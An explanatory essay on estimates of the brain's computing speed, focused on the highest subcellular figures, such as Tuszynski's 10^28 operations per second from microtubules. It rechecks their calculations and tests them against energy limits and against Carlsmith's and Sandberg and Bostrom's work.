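# Microtubule and quantum theories of the brain as the highest estimates of brain compute

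## What brain compute estimates are and why their highest values matter

Brain compute is the computing speed that would let a machine with the right software perform tasks as well as a human brain. Researchers usually give it in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. No instrument can measure brain compute directly, so people estimate it, and their estimates differ by many powers of ten. Most fall between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. A few people have counted events inside neurons instead of signals between them, and their estimates reach 10^28 FLOP/s. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff propose that the brain uses quantum states, as well as physics that no computer can reproduce at any speed.

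### The brain as a yardstick for AI

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made one of the best-known early estimates. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI improves at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. If so, the date when computers reach the brain's speed is a rough guide to the date of human-level AI. He based his estimate of that speed on the retina (*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, 1998). The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, which makes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10^14 instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

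In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil instead multiplied the brain's 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second for each, and got 2×10^16 calculations per second (reported in Carlsmith 2020, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*).

Joseph Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation (since renamed Coefficient Giving) that wanted to know when AI systems might do what people do. By then the hardware in Moravec's forecast was more or less available, as a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020 ran at roughly 10^14 FLOP/s. But human-level AI had not arrived. A fast machine still needs software, and machine learning produces software through training, which requires running the system a great many times. One image classifier that Carlsmith cites uses about 10^10 operations to label a picture but took about 10^19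 to train, a billion times as many. His colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore used the brain figure differently in her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. She took it as a guide to how large a human-level system might be, and from that estimated how much computation its training would take and when someone could afford it.

In both kinds of forecast, an error in the estimate of brain compute changes the predicted date. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated that the computing power a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years. At those rates, raising the brain estimate from 10^15 to 10^28 delays the date by 48 to 83 years. The growth rates are old, and a developer with a bigger budget could buy enough compute sooner, but it would be hard to cover a 10^13-fold increase by spending more.

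### The ordinary estimate

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends them along a fibre called an axon. When the voltage across its outer membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical spike down the axon to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There the spike can release chemicals that cross a gap of about 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and slightly raise or lower the next cell's voltage.

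The usual estimate counts the signals that synapses pass between neurons. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with 10^3 to 10^4 synapses each, or 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in all. If each synapse passes on 1 to 100 signals per second, the total is 10^14 to 10^17 signals per second. The simplest model treats each signal as one addition, of the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's voltage, which gives an estimate of 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

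Carlsmith thinks 100 signals per second is too many. Recordings from living brains mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10 per second, and spikes use so much energy that, by one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 per second per neuron would take more than the whole brain normally consumes. He uses a rate of 0.1 to 1 per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second across the brain. He also allows up to 100 operations per signal, to cover how a synapse's effect rises and fades and how its strength changes with learning. This gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. His separate estimate of the compute needed to work out when each neuron fires falls in the same range.

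He calls this the mechanistic method, which estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. His report also covers three other methods.

- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, as Moravec did with the retina, and scales up to the whole.
- The limit method starts from the brain's energy supply, about 20 watts, and uses the least energy that erasing a bit must cost (the Landauer limit) to look for a ceiling.
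- The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information around, and infers from that how fast the brain is likely to compute.

Carlsmith gives the mechanistic method the most weight and thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough. Many published figures agree with his range, but this is weaker support than it looks because most of them come from the same multiplication with slightly different inputs. Carlsmith points out that if the basic approach is wrong, none of these figures is a good guide. People who believe that the important work happens inside the neuron think the approach is wrong.

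### Sufficient compute, emulation and physical events

Very high estimates often measure something other than what AI forecasters want to know, which is how much compute is sufficient for a task by any method. An emulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom use the word, must reproduce a system's internal workings step by step as well as its outward behaviour. The number of physical events in a system is a third quantity, and it need not be close to the compute needed for either the task or the emulation.

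The compute needed to emulate an old games console depends heavily on how much detail the emulator reproduces. According to an article excerpted in Slashdot's *A Quest For the Perfect SNES Emulator*, a PC with a 25 MHz processor could play Super Nintendo games in the 1990s, while a program that reproduces the console accurately may need up to 3 GHz, or 120 times the clock speed. The player may hardly notice the difference. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) used a more detailed simulation, which tracks the voltage on every wire and the state of all 3,510 transistors in the chip of an early Atari console. It runs games such as Donkey Kong, which can be played without this much detail, and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data for every second. By Carlsmith's figures, another such simulation, of a nearly identical chip, took a modern computer about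 a million clock cycles for each cycle of the old chip.

Counting parts misleads in the same way. The $10,000 graphics processor has about 2×10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume that each transistor performs one operation per tick and estimate 2×10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high.

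Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power a brain emulation would need at different levels of detail, and when $1 million might buy that much. They extrapolated the earlier year in each row of the table below from supercomputers and the later year from ordinary computers.

| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Earliest year for $1 million, as forecast in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008–2023 |
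| Individual spiking neurons and their synapses | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
| Voltages and ion channels in small compartments of each cell | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| Concentrations of small molecules in each compartment | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052–2100 |
| Every single molecule | 10^43 | 2111–2201 |
| Quantum interactions | no figure | no figure |

These numbers are rough, and Carlsmith notes that the entry for spiking neurons does not fit the method behind the rest of the table (the inputs multiply to 10^19). The table does show how much the estimates depend on the level of detail at which a modeller can stop. Sandberg and Bostrom discuss this as scale separation. A modeller can leave out small-scale details when the large-scale behaviour is insensitive to them, as the logic of a computer is to the exact currents in its wires. In a system such as a turbulent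 fluid, small disturbances keep growing, so no detail can safely be left out. Participants in an informal poll at the workshop behind their report placed the necessary level for the brain somewhere between spiking neurons and the concentrations of small molecules, although a couple thought that details of proteins might matter at first.

Carlsmith gives an argument for stopping near the top of the table. A process inside a neuron can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can summarise or omit the rest of the cell. The argument does not establish how complicated the summary has to be, or that any budget is the smallest possible. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge like it, but a better design might use far fewer.

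### Microtubules and quantum states

A neuron contains many structures that the ordinary estimate leaves out. Microtubules, for example, are hollow protein tubes about 25 nanometres wide, slightly wider than the gap at a synapse. They stiffen the cell's long branches and serve as tracks along which other proteins carry cargo. Plants, fungi and animals all have them, and in dividing cells they pull the chromosomes apart. Their walls are made of copies of a protein called tubulin, stacked end to end and side by side.

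Unlike those facts, the proposal that tubulin also computes is disputed. If each tubulin can switch between two or more states, and its neighbours influence which state it takes, then a microtubule is a little like a row of bits in a computer, and a neuron contains a very large number of them. Counting each switch as an operation gives a subcellular estimate, meaning one based on the parts inside neurons. This estimate will be far higher than the synaptic one.

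Penrose and Hameroff add quantum mechanics. A quantum system with two distinct configurations, such as a particle that might sit on the left or on the right, can be in a superposition, a single state that combines both. The two parts of a superposition interfere with each other as overlapping waves do, which changes how often each measurement result occurs. This makes a superposition different from a particle that is in one place or the other without our knowing which. A qubit is a two-state system of this kind that carries information. Qubits are hard for ordinary computers to simulate because a complete description of n qubits generally takes 2^n numbers. For 300 qubits, that is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Qubits are also fragile. Heat, stray light or a passing molecule can carry away information about which configuration the system is in, after which the interference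 is gone for practical purposes. Physicists call this loss decoherence, and it is the main reason engineers keep many quantum computers extremely cold.

In the Penrose–Hameroff theory (orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR), superpositions of tubulin survive long enough to collapse in a special way, and these collapses produce consciousness. Penrose holds that this process is non-computable, meaning that no program could reproduce it, however fast the computer. Carlsmith sets quantum dynamics aside and assumes that ordinary computers can in principle do what brains do. He also leaves out non-quantum signalling in microtubules, partly for lack of time. His central range therefore rests on the assumption that these theories are wrong or irrelevant, so it cannot be used as evidence for that assumption.

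### Priors and the upper tail

Because the estimates are so far apart, forecasters usually spread probability over the whole range instead of picking one number, with more on the values that seem likelier. A prior is the distribution a forecaster holds before considering a particular piece of evidence, such as a new experiment on microtubules. The upper tail is the part of the distribution that covers very high values, here those above about 10^21 FLOP/s, to which Carlsmith gives less than 10 percent. An improbable theory can still matter in the upper tail because little else supports values that high.

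The prior an expert starts with strongly influences their final estimate. Carlsmith found that some experts started with simple neuron models that had worked and wanted a reason to add complexity, while others started with the full complexity of the cell and wanted proof that any of it could be left out. Neuroscience can rarely supply either. Carlsmith thinks that being unable to rule out a high figure doesn't make it the best guess. That seems right, but it settles only where the middle of the distribution should lie and gives little guidance on how much probability to give very high figures.

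For a microtubule theory to put real weight there, all of the following have to hold:

1. Microtubules process information, in addition to supporting the cell and carrying its cargo.
2. They do so very fast, or by quantum means.
3. Behaviour depends on that processing, so that a brain without it would perform tasks differently or worse.
4. An AI system has to match the processing in order to perform the same tasks, and cannot reach the same results by a cheaper route.

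Each of these claims needs separate evidence. Microtubules might switch states very quickly without changing when any neuron fires. They might also contribute to human thought even though a computer could do the same work another way, just as a PC can run an old game without simulating the original machine's transistors. The probability that all the claims are true can be no higher than the probability of the least likely one.

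## How the figure of 10^28 operations per second was calculated

The figure of 10^28 comes from a talk about microtubules by Jack Tuszynski (2006), a physicist at the University of Alberta, who multiplied a few round numbers to get it. Most other subcellular estimates were calculated in the same way, by multiplying the number of some small part in each neuron by the number of neurons and by how often each part changes.

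### Tuszynski's calculation

Tuszynski began with the number of states that one tubulin dimer, a pair of similar proteins, can be in. Each half of the dimer has a short, negatively charged tail on the surface of the microtubule. The charge usually keeps the tail upright, but the tail can also bend over and attach to a positively charged spot. Two tails with two positions each give 4 combinations. Electrons that hop between two places inside the dimer multiply this number by at least 4. GTP, a molecule that supplies energy, doubles it again by giving the dimer a high-energy and a low-energy state. The total is 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states per dimer.

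He then scaled up from the dimer to the brain:

1. A microtubule has 13 dimers in each ring, and one of medium size has 1,250 rings. That makes 16,250 dimers, which he says hold about 100 kilobytes.
2. A neuron holds about 1 gigabyte, which implies 10,000 microtubules.
3. The brain has 10^10 neurons and therefore holds 10^19 bytes.
4. The states change about once a nanosecond, or 10^9 times per second. Multiplying 10^19 bytes by 10^9 gives 10^28, which Tuszynski calls "flops" and considers conservative.

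The calculation assumes classical computing. Each dimer is always in one of 32 states, never in a superposition, and doubling the number of dimers only doubles the capacity. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on Orch OR, and proof that quantum states can or cannot survive in the brain would neither support nor refute it.

The first step contains a mistake. A dimer with 32 possible states stores 5 bits, because five binary digits have 32 combinations, so 16,250 dimers hold about 10 kilobytes. Tuszynski seems to have counted each state as a separate bit, which gives 65 kilobytes, or roughly the 100 he reports. He also gives no reason for counting one operation per byte in the last step. One operation per dimer would give 1.6×10^27. The inputs rely on the positions of the tails and the way passing ions affect them, which his group found in computer simulations and not in living neurons.

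The table below changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Tuszynski's value | Alternative | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information per dimer | about 32 bits | 5 bits, the correct value for 32 states | 10^27 |
| Length of a microtubule | 1,250 rings (10 microns) | 125 rings (1 micron) | 10^27 |
| Neurons in the brain | 10^10 | 10^11, the usual figure | 10^29 |
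| Unit that performs an operation | byte | bit | 8×10^28 |
| Changes per second | 10^9 | 10^7, the rate Hameroff uses | 10^26 |
| Changes per second | 10^9 | 10^12, one per picosecond | 10^31 |

Correcting both the information per dimer and the number of neurons leaves the figure at 10^28, because one correction divides it by ten and the other multiplies it by ten. The switching rate matters most. Tuszynski says the states could change on any timescale from picoseconds to nanoseconds, a 1,000-fold range. Using the lowest value for every input gives 10^24 operations per second, and using the highest gives nearly 10^33.

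### Hameroff's versions

Stuart Hameroff and his colleagues described microtubules as computers in the 1980s. In one kind of model, the microtubule is a cellular automaton, a grid in which the next state of each cell depends on the present states of its neighbours. Each cell is a tubulin, which for simplicity has only two states.

Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, estimate that a neuron contains 10^9 tubulins and assume that each switches 10^7 times per second. That makes 10^16 operations per second in one neuron, which they point out is the same as the usual figure for the whole brain based on synaptic signals. If each of the brain's 10^11 neurons performs 10^16 operations per second, the total is 10^27. In other versions, Hameroff uses 10^8 tubulins per neuron, which lowers the total to 10^26.

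The rate of 10^7 per second is an assumption here too. Hameroff and Penrose note that proteins change shape on timescales from 10^-6 to 10^-11 seconds. With their estimate of 10^20 tubulins in the brain, those timescales would give from 10^26 to 10^31 operations per second.

Srivastava, Sahni and Satsangi (2015), in *Modelling Microtubules in the Brain as n-qudit Quantum Hopfield Network and Beyond*, also give 10^26 operations per second for the brain, but this is not a separate estimate, because they take the number of tubulins and the switching rate from Penrose and Hameroff. They also calculate how much the brain can store, using the same 32 states per dimer, 13 dimers per ring and 1,250 rings per microtubule as Tuszynski. They correctly use 5 bits per dimer and get 10 kilobytes per microtubule. They reach the same total as Tuszynski, 10^19 bytes, because they assume ten times as many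 neurons. Multiplying that total by Tuszynski's rate gives 10^28 operations per second, and multiplying it by Hameroff's rate gives 10^26.

Their paper describes a microtubule with 1,250 rings as 1 micron long, but it also gives the length of a dimer as 8 nanometres, which would make the microtubule 10 microns long. A 1-micron tube would have 125 rings and hold about 1 kilobyte. The error is probably in the length, because 10,000 tubes of 1,250 rings contain about 1.6×10^8 dimers, close to the 10^8 per neuron that they give elsewhere. It does not affect their figure of 10^26, which they calculated from the number of tubulins in a neuron without using the length of a microtubule.

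### The figures as an argument against AI forecasts

Hameroff used these numbers to argue that human-level AI is much further away than forecasters think. In October 2009 he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the prospect of machines surpassing human intelligence. According to The New Atlantis (2009), he said that his microtubule model gives the brain 10^25 operations per second. His usual calculation gives this result if the brain has 10^10 neurons instead of 10^11. The magazine's reporter objected that there is no standard operation to count, since one computer may need thousands of steps for something that another does in one.

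Hameroff explained the argument more fully in a podcast interview, Skeptiko's *Dr. Stuart Hameroff On Quantum Consciousness and Moving Singularity Goal Posts*. He said that AI researchers treat a neuron as a switch that fires or doesn't, and so estimate about 10^15 operations per second for the brain. Counting tubulins, he said, gives 10^26 even without quantum effects, and this alone moves the goalpost "way, way downstream into the future". But the inputs he attributed to AI researchers, 100 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 1,000 firings per second, multiply to 10^17, so the gap is smaller than he claimed.

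Danaylov (2013), in *Dr. Stuart Hameroff*, reports a second interview, in which Hameroff called the comparison of a neuron to a bit "a tremendous insult to neurons". According to Danaylov, Hameroff's 1987 book *Ultimate Computing* ended with the idea of downloading human consciousness into large arrays of microtubules, but Hameroff later decided that no amount of computation could explain conscious experience, and he began to work with Penrose in the early 1990s.

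Hameroff therefore has two objections to AI forecasts, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The first, based on the figure of 10^26, implies only that AI will take longer, since fast enough computers would reach that figure. The second is that thought is non-computable, and if that is true, the number of tubulins doesn't affect whether a computer could reproduce it.

### Counting every protein, or every molecule

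Thagard, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo, made a similar argument in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002), before either Tuszynski's talk or the Singularity Summit. He objected that Kurzweil and Moravec had ignored the brain's chemistry. Proteins inside a cell can act as on-off switches, and hormones let a neuron influence others far beyond its own synapses. He suggested counting each protein as a small processor. There are about a billion proteins in a cell and 100 billion neurons in the brain, and he gives the product as 10^17. He multiplied this by a million, his guess at how many neurons one neuron might influence through hormones, and got 10^23 calculations per second.

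A billion times 100 billion is 10^20, and multiplying that by a million gives 10^26, which should have been the result. It also isn't a speed, because the million is a number of connections and Thagard never says how often each one is used. At the 200 calculations per second that Kurzweil assumed for each synapse, the corrected total would be 2×10^28, which happens to be close to Tuszynski's figure. Thagard was cautious about treating every protein as a processor, and he allowed that people might build intelligent computers by other means, as IBM did with its chess machine.

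The high figures in Sandberg and Bostrom's emulation study, by contrast, are estimates of the computation needed to simulate the brain's molecules. To simulate the states of protein complexes, for example, Sandberg and Bostrom divide the brain into 10^16 compartments, each with 1,000 kinds of protein in 10 possible states, which makes 10^20 quantities. They assume 1,000 FLOP to update each quantity and 10^4 updates per second, which gives 10^27 FLOP/s. If the simulation must also track how the complexes are distributed, it has 10^21 quantities and needs 10^6 updates per second, which gives 10^30 FLOP/s.

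Simulating every molecule separately takes 10^43 FLOP/s, up from 10^30. The simulation has to track 10^25 molecules, 10,000 times as many items as before, but most of the increase comes from updating them a billion times as often.

Tuszynski counted each change in the brain as one operation, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom allow 1,000 FLOP for simulating a change. At that rate, simulating his 10^28 changes per second would take 10^31 FLOP/s. However, they list his figure in FLOP/s in an appendix of published estimates, and class it as an estimate at the level of single molecules, for which their own figure is 10^43 FLOP/s.

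The appendix brought Tuszynski's number to AI forecasters' attention. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a reference page by a group that studies the future of AI, reproduces the list and gives the range of published estimates as 10^12 to 10^28. The page warns that its authors have not reviewed the estimates and that some do not look credible to them.

### Estimates from the physical limits of computation

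Philip Kurian, who runs a quantum biology laboratory at Howard University, uses physics to look for an upper limit on computation in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (2025). He counts an operation whenever a system changes from one quantum state to another that is perfectly distinguishable from it, as 0 is from 1. An operation in this sense need not affect what an organism does. According to the Margolus–Levitin theorem, each such change takes at least πħ/2E, where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy and ħ is a constant of nature, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. More energy allows more operations per second.

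Kurian applies the definition to the protein fibres of the cell's skeleton, which include microtubules. These fibres contain large networks of tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light. When many tryptophans share the energy of a single photon, they can release it faster than one could alone, an effect called superradiance. Kurian's group has reported signs of superradiance in protein fibres at room temperature. The theorem would allow about 10^15 operations per second for an ultraviolet photon. Kurian puts the limit for the fibres at about 10^13, based on the calculated lifetimes of the shared states and on laser measurements.

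Kurian assumes 1,000 fibres in each axon. If each fibre performs 10^13 operations per second, a human brain with 10^11 neurons would perform 10^27. But elsewhere in the paper he assigns 10^13 to the whole bundle of fibres in an axon, which makes the total 10^24.

A brain could not sustain either rate. Kurian calculates that correcting errors at the lower rate would release up to 10^5 watts, 5,000 times the brain's power supply. At the higher rate, if each operation used one ultraviolet photon, the brain would need about 700 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces.

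Kurian also calculates a "time to singularity" of 160 years. This is the time until ordinary computers will have performed as many operations as all complex life in the history of the Earth, if the computers' total doubles every two years. It is unrelated to when a machine could do the work of one brain.

Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, tried to verify Kurian's result and got much lower numbers. They count only molecular changes with a biological function, such as making or breaking a chemical bond. For all life on Earth they estimate 10^33 to 10^35 such changes per second, while Kurian's limit is 10^41. In the brain, they count each time a synapse releases a signalling molecule or the next cell binds one. With 10^11 neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron, 10^4 molecules per signal and 10 signals per second, they get 10^19 per second.

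They also show that the figure depends heavily on what counts as one operation. If each firing of a neuron or synapse counts as one, their figure for the brain falls to between 10^15 and 10^18 operations per second. If only the information in the spikes counts, it is a few trillion per second.

Their estimate for the whole body, 10^20 to 10^22, looks too high. They say 1 to 10 percent of the body's 100 watts goes into these changes and each change takes 0.1 to 1 electronvolt (an electronvolt is 1.6×10^-19 joules). Those inputs give about 6×10^18 to 6×10^20 changes per second. Their published range fits only if all 100 watts go into the changes.

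The table below collects the estimates. The totals for Hameroff and Penrose and for Kurian follow from their figures for single neurons and fibres. The last four rows include Sandberg and Bostrom's 1,000 FLOP per update.

| Source | Unit counted | Number in the brain | Rate per second | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuszynski | Byte of tubulin states | 10^19 | 10^9 | 10^28 |
| Hameroff, in The New Atlantis | Microtubule operation | not given | not given | 10^25 |
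| Hameroff, on Skeptiko | Tubulin | 10^19 | 10^7 | 10^26 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Tubulin | 10^19 | 10^7 | 10^26 |
| Hameroff and Penrose | Tubulin | 10^20 | 10^7 | 10^27 |
| Thagard | Protein, times neurons influenced | 10^17 × 10^6 | none | 10^23 (corrected: 10^26) |
| Kurian | Light-excited fibre or bundle | 10^11 to 10^14 | 10^13 | 10^24 to 10^27 |
| Lloyd and Reilly | Signalling molecule released or bound | 10^18 | 10 | 10^19 |
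| Sandberg and Bostrom | Amount of each protein | 10^19 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | State of each protein complex | 10^20 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Distribution of complexes | 10^21 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Single molecule | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

The first five rows amount to little more than one estimate, so the fact that several of these results lie between 10^25 and 10^28 doesn't show agreement among independent researchers. Four of the five are versions of Hameroff's multiplication. The other is by Tuszynski, who has written with Hameroff on quantum computation in microtubules and whose inputs imply about the same number of tubulins per neuron.

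*Morphological computational capacity of Physarum polycephalum* (Bajpai, Lucas-DeMott and colleagues, 2025), a later study from Kurian's group, reached 10^28 for a slime mould, a single-celled organism that has no neurons but can find efficient routes between pieces of food. The researchers photographed more than 500 samples every 30 minutes for one to three days. They used the area the organism covered and the chemical energy available to it to calculate that it could perform at most 10^33 operations in 24 hours, or about 10^28 per second, the same as Tuszynski's figure for the human brain. The limit is so high because their formula divides the available energy by πħ, an extremely small number. By that formula, 10^28 operations per second takes only about 4 millionths of a joule, roughly the energy needed to lift a 0.4-milligram grain of sand by one metre.

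## Whether molecular switching counts as computation

Tuszynski and Hameroff count how often tubulins change state and call the total a number of operations. That label is right only if the changes compute something. Molecules in any warm material change state constantly, and hardly any of those changes compute anything.

### What makes a change an operation

In a computer chip, a logic gate's output depends on its inputs by a fixed rule and lasts long enough for the next gate to use. Flipping that output will often change the final answer. A physical change in a brain can reasonably count as an operation if, likewise, the new state depends in a regular way on earlier states of other parts, and a different outcome would have changed later states that affect behaviour. In practice, those later states are the signals that neurons send.

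Thermal jitter, the random motion of molecules due to heat, doesn't meet these conditions. A glass of water shows why both are necessary. It contains about 8×10^24 molecules, each of which rearranges its bonds with its neighbours roughly every picosecond. That makes nearly 10^37 changes per second, hundreds of millions of times Tuszynski's figure for the brain. The water meets the first condition, because each molecule's next position depends on where its neighbours are, as in a cellular automaton. But it fails the second, because nothing that matters depends on which arrangement the molecules are in. Stirring the water moves all of them, and it still behaves in the same way. Someone could label the arrangements as the steps of a long calculation, but they would have to do the calculation first to know which labels to use.

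The answer is less clear for brains than for water, because very small events in a brain can affect behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision, and note that chance reactions among a few molecules can determine whether a gene switches on. However, a random event can make a difference without contributing to a computation. If another random event would have served equally well, a model can replace it with a random number generator, which takes very little computing power. The question for tubulin is therefore whether a neuron's output depends in a regular way on the particular pattern of tubulin states.

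### The energy cost of an operation

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum energy cost, which follows from the rule that total entropy cannot fall:

1. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin).
2. Erasing the bit sets it to 0 whatever it was before, so its entropy falls to zero.
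3. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2 of entropy.
4. Heat Q that flows into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

Erasing one bit at body temperature, 310 kelvin, takes at least 3×10^-21 joules. Ordinary computers erase bits all the time. For example, a machine that adds two numbers and keeps only the answer, 81, has no record of whether they were 58 and 23 or 50 and 31.

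Carlsmith divides the brain's power supply of 20 watts by the Landauer limit and gets at most 7×10^21 bit erasures per second. This limit is generous, since by one estimate he cites, about 40 percent of the brain's energy goes to upkeep such as making proteins. If each of Tuszynski's 10^28 operations per second erased one bit, the brain would need 30 megawatts, about 1.5 million times its actual supply. That much power would bring it to a boil in about a hundredth of a second. Hameroff's 10^27 would need 3 megawatts.

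The shortfall is as large for a single tubulin. If the brain shared its 20 watts equally among 10^19 tubulins and used all of it for erasures, each tubulin would have enough energy for several hundred erasures per second. Hameroff assumes 10^7 changes per second and Tuszynski 10^9.

Real molecular changes usually take more energy than the Landauer limit. Georgiev, in *Revisiting the microtubule based quantum models of mind*, puts the energy difference between the straight and bent shapes of tubulin at about 0.4 electronvolts, roughly 20 times that limit. A molecule of ATP, the cell's main fuel, releases even more. The table shows how many changes per tubulin the available energy would allow if each change used these amounts.

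| Energy used for each change | Joules | Changes per tubulin per second |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit for one bit | 3×10^-21 | 700 |
| Bending a tubulin | 6×10^-20 | 30 |
| One molecule of ATP | 1×10^-19 | 20 |

Georgiev also argues that GTP, the fuel molecule that tubulin carries, cannot power repeated switching. Each dimer holds two GTP molecules, one of which never breaks down. The other breaks down once, soon after the dimer joins a microtubule, and what is left of it stays trapped in the dimer. Only the dimers at the end of the microtubule may still have usable GTP, and if they use it the microtubule can rapidly fall apart. A dimer inside a stable microtubule therefore can't switch a billion times per second between the high-energy and low-energy states that Tuszynski counts.

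Tubulin's tails may still move as fast as Tuszynski says. Thermal motion can push a tail down with energy from the surroundings, and that energy returns to the surroundings when the tail comes back up, so the movement requires no net energy. But heat also destroys any result that the tail's position might have recorded. The cell has to use energy to make the position depend on something other than heat and to write a new value over the old one.

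### Ways around the limit

The Landauer limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erases anything can in principle use almost no energy. Such a reversible computer keeps enough information to work back from each result to its inputs. For example, it can make multiplication reversible by saving one of the two numbers along with the answer. Any program can run this way with modest extra time and memory. The machine saves its intermediate results, then clears them by running the calculation backwards.

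To perform 10^28 operations per second on 20 watts, a brain computing reversibly could lose no more than 2×10^-27 joules on each, less than a millionth of the Landauer limit. It could correct at most one error in every 1.5 million operations, because correcting an error erases information. Carlsmith quotes Michael Frank, a researcher in reversible computing, who thinks that useful reversible computers would need engineering so precise that today's best devices would look like chiselled stone tablets beside them. Cells are warm and noisy, and they often move molecules by diffusion, which is irreversible. Even protein synthesis, which is very efficient, uses about ten times the Landauer limit for each amino acid added, according to research that Carlsmith cites. That is about 15 million times the energy that each operation could lose.

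Quantum computing avoids the limit too, because quantum operations are reversible until measurement. For some problems, a few quantum operations can also replace very many ordinary ones. To compute this way, the cell would have to keep its tubulins in superposition, control how they affect one another, and use the result to change the neuron's firing. Researchers dispute whether superpositions could last long enough in warm tissue. Even if they could, this wouldn't support Tuszynski's figure, which counts tubulins that are always in one definite state.

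A third possibility is that one erasure accompanies many useful operations. Analog circuits, which compute with continuous currents instead of 0s and 1s, can do more with each component than digital ones. In a comparison Carlsmith cites, an analog circuit multiplies two 8-bit numbers with 4 to 8 transistors, while a digital circuit needs about 3,000. Reaching 10^28 would take 1.5 million operations for every bit erased. Some molecular events might be worth that many operations, since a computer can take a very long time to work out how a protein folds. The switching in Hameroff's simplest models is not, because each tubulin's next state depends only on its own state and those of its six neighbours. Each tubulin has two possible states, so a computer can look up the next one in a table of 128 entries.

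### Carlsmith's limit method

To turn the limit on erasures into a ceiling on the FLOP/s an AI would need, Carlsmith also has to assume that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about that operation. If both assumptions are true, 7×10^21 FLOP/s is enough.

The ceiling falls to about 10^21 FLOP/s if an operation on 8-bit numbers erases at least 8 bits, and to about 10^19 if it erases about 500, as today's multiplier circuits do in producing an 8-bit answer. Carlsmith also estimates a limit from the brain's use of ATP, the molecule that fuels its cells. The brain can use at most about 2×10^20 ATP molecules per second, so if each useful operation takes at least one, roughly 10^20 FLOP/s is enough.

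Several of the experts he consulted were quite confident that the true requirement is several powers of ten below the Landauer ceiling. Two physicists, Jess Riedel and Jared Kaplan, expected both assumptions to hold. Riedel pointed out that perception discards huge amounts of information, as when trillions of photons reach the eye and the brain has to decide only whether to dodge a rock to the left or the right. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules per FLOP, which would put the ceiling at about 2×10^19. Frank was less sure. He thought some brain processes might be nearly reversible and play a part in computation.

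Carlsmith considers a requirement above 7×10^21 FLOP/s very unlikely, but he doesn't call the method conclusive, because Landauer's principle limits erasures, not FLOP. For example, factoring a number into two primes need not erase anything, since the factors determine the number, yet it can take a computer an enormous number of FLOP. He is most persuaded by the evidence that the brain's known mechanisms waste energy. A spike uses more than 10^10 times the Landauer limit to send what may be a single bit.

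This evidence is weaker against microtubule theories than against other high estimates, because their supporters say that the important processing happens in a mechanism nobody has yet measured properly. The energy limit is harder for them to avoid. They need one of the ways around it to get near 10^28, though not to exceed 10^21. If 10^19 tubulins each switched 100 times per second and every switch were a useful operation, the total would be 10^21 operations per second, which 20 watts could in principle power.

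### Whether one tubulin can influence the next

A microtubule can compute as Hameroff suggests only if tubulins affect their neighbours more strongly than heat does. Georgiev and Glazebrook (2007), in *Conformational Dynamics and Thermal Cones of C-terminal Tubulin Tails in Neuronal Microtubules*, calculated how strongly the tubulins' tails repel each other. They treated each tail as a stiff rod 5 nanometres long, carrying ten negative charges and surrounded by eight other tails. Positive ions in the cell's salty fluid gather around the negative charges and partly cancel them, which weakens the repulsion. It becomes very weak beyond a distance called the Debye length, which they put at 0.79 nanometres, and the nearest tails are 4 nanometres apart.

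They concluded that the interaction energy between neighbouring tails is 10^8 times smaller than the thermal energy, kT. If so, a moving tail has no noticeable effect on the next one, and no wave of movement can travel along the microtubule. They allow an exception for tails that lean so far that they almost touch, and possibly for tails to which the cell has attached extra charged chains.

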